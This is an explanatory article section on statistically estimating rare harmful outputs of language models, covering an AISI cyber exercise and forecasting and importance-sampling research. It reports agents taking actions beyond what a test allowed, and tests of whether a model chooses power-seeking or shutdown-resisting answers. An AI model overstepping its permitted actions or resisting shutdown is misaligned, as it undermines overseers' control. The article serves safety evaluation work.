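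### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Incidents can be more informative when several could have occurred in the same run. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a cybersecurity exercise and ran it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 actions that went beyond what the test allowed, spread across 10 of the runs.

If 19 independent events had fallen at random on 122 runs, they would have touched about

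122·(1 − (121/122)^19) ≈ 18

of them. The actions were therefore clustered, but part of the clustering comes from differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs had none. For Mythos 5 alone, 17 independent actions would have touched about 14 runs, give or take one or two, so 9 is still unusually few.

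Actions within one run also share a context. Once an agent has overstepped, that action stays in its context and may make further oversteps more likely. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. It is therefore better to count runs than actions, and Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%.

The clustering could mean that those runs began from unusually dangerous inputs, but a chance first step followed by several that depended on it would produce the same pattern. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, which may have raised p, but agents also overstepped in some correctly configured runs. To tell the two explanations apart, AISI would have to restart the affected runs many times from the same point and compare them with restarts of the other runs.

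AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the 21% figure is also not a rate for ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

### Forecasting the worst query

A developer can learn more from knowing p for each test query than from knowing only whether a single answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. They call p the elicitation probability of a query's exact text, and apply it to any unwanted behaviour, not just harmful answers.

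They define Q(n) as the value of p that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. It serves as a forecast of the largest p among n queries. From the same curve they calculate how many queries have a p above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries receives one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The difficulty is that a test with 1,000 queries contains no direct information about the worst query in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fill the gap with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. They first convert each probability to a score,

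ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and stretches out the differences between very small probabilities. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three standard distributions after rescaling. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding a score ψ is

1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)).

The constants μ and β set its position and spread. For high scores the expression is close to e^(−(ψ−μ)/β), so its logarithm falls along a straight line as ψ rises. Setting the chance equal to 1/n gives a score of μ + β·log n, and converting the score back to a probability gives

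−log Q(n) = e^(−μ)·n^(−β).

This is also a power law, but here n is the number of different queries, whereas for Hughes and colleagues it was the number of attempts at the same request. Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the ten highest scores in the test set, because it should be straight only in the tail.

They chose the Gumbel distribution over the other two by analogy. A language model's average error falls as a power law with more training, and drawing more queries in search of a bad one resembles further optimisation. The analogy makes the choice plausible but does not prove it correct, so the method should be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

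In an invented example, the top 1% of queries have a p of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 1 in 10,000. The value of −log Q(n) then falls by a third with each tenfold increase in n.

| Queries (n) | −log Q(n) | Largest p to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

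A test with 1,000 queries and one answer to each would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. Over a million queries, the same model would give roughly one harmful answer, although no single query would be likely to produce one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and for up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one harmful answer.

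They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that favor seeking power or resisting shutdown. For this test they varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model), using 100,000 machine-written versions for ordinary fields such as sales and medicine. This is closer to normal use, although a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in practice.

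The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, not just the highest ones.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: largest p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
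| Misaligned choices: largest p | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts with p above 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the largest p in the misuse tests were within a factor of ten. If both results cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets reduced the average error, to between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000 queries. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the baseline's in 72%, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

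Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it. A computer can calculate these probabilities in a single pass, but they don't measure how likely a user is to receive a harmful answer of any kind. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. Their forecasts of the largest p, for up to 10,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average (0.17 orders of magnitude). When the largest p was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

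The results are evidence against a single rate shared by all queries, because if every query had the same p, the largest p would not change with the number of queries drawn. But Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no query routinely produced one. Rare harmful answers in a large deployment can therefore come from many queries with small, unequal probabilities, even if there is no input on which the model reliably complies.

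### When the sample misses a kind of query

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by splitting one pool of queries at random, so their forecast errors measure only the effect of having more queries. Their forecasts don't cover kinds of input absent from the pool.

Suppose that, in the invented example, one query in 50,000 is of a kind that the test's designers did not think of, with p = 0.5. A random test set of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these. The ten highest scores then all come from familiar queries, and the fitted line still gives 1.7% as the largest p to expect among 100,000 queries. But about two of those 100,000 will have a p of 50%. The line misses them, even though it fits the test scores well, because the rare kind lies on a different curve.

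Forecasts of this sort therefore work best when dangerous queries are more extreme versions of those in the test set. They fail when a separate kind of dangerous query is too rare to be sampled, which is when a warning would be most useful. A larger random sample would eventually include the rare kind, but no sample of last year's traffic would include a kind that arrived with a newer feature. Jones and colleagues suggest using recent traffic or a small trial release, and repeating the forecast as new queries come in. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

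Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones adds further uncertainty because it spans six orders of magnitude, twice the range the researchers tested. A rare kind of query that has no effect among 100,000 may dominate among a billion, although they regard the larger range as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that harmless rewrites of a query could change its p by several orders of magnitude. A test with one wording per question therefore captures little of the variation among real users, who phrase the same question in many ways. The researchers report that with accurate values of p for enough queries, extreme-value methods can still predict the average and worst-case p for unseen queries.

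### Probabilities too small to sample

All these forecasts depend on values of p, and measuring small ones takes many samples. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests in their plain wording. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo 3 7B to 0.3%. After 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%. A single automatic judge graded more than three million answers per model, so part of the rise may come from harmless answers that it marked as harmful.

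To avoid so much sampling, they use importance sampling. They draw answers from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then multiply each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the modified model.

The average of these weights over all the answers drawn is an unbiased estimate of p. If the modified model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts for one thousandth. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate a p of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's token probabilities. It estimates how likely one query is to produce harm, but not how often users send such a query.

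The reverse problem is to estimate how often a rare input turns up. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studied this at temperature 0, where a rare output can come only from a rare input. Wu and Hilton drew random inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of English words or code snippets, and estimated how often a small model would rank a particular token highest.

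The chosen tokens had true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost never have found one.

Two of their methods used importance sampling on the inputs. They searched for inputs that produced the token and corrected for how much more often the search visited them than random drawing would. The other two recorded the model's internal activations or token scores on random inputs, fitted a distribution to them, and extrapolated to the region where the token would have the highest score, so they could work without finding an input that produced it. The better of these two split each activation into two parts and treated the parts as independent. Recombining the parts from 65,000 inputs gives more than four billion artificial activations without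 running the model again.

Searching for inputs gave more accurate estimates than methods based on activations, but it fails when the inputs that matter are too hard to find. Even a wide search can miss a hidden mode, as a random test set can. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that can't feasibly be traced back to its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is hopeless, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. They see this as a reason to still develop activation-based methods. Their experiments covered only single tokens in models with one to four layers, a much simpler task than estimating how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

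Later work extends both approaches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps the same task and range of probabilities but searches among internal activations, which can be changed in small steps, instead of among texts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques that physicists and chemists use to sample rare events in simulations.

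*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates probabilities from outputs alone, for models whose internals are not available. It tests ten open models and two leading commercial ones for prompts that make them consume extreme amounts of computing resources, which is much easier to measure than harmful advice. Its estimates are probabilities under a chosen reference distribution of prompts, so a developer who wants a rate for real users first needs a distribution that resembles their traffic.
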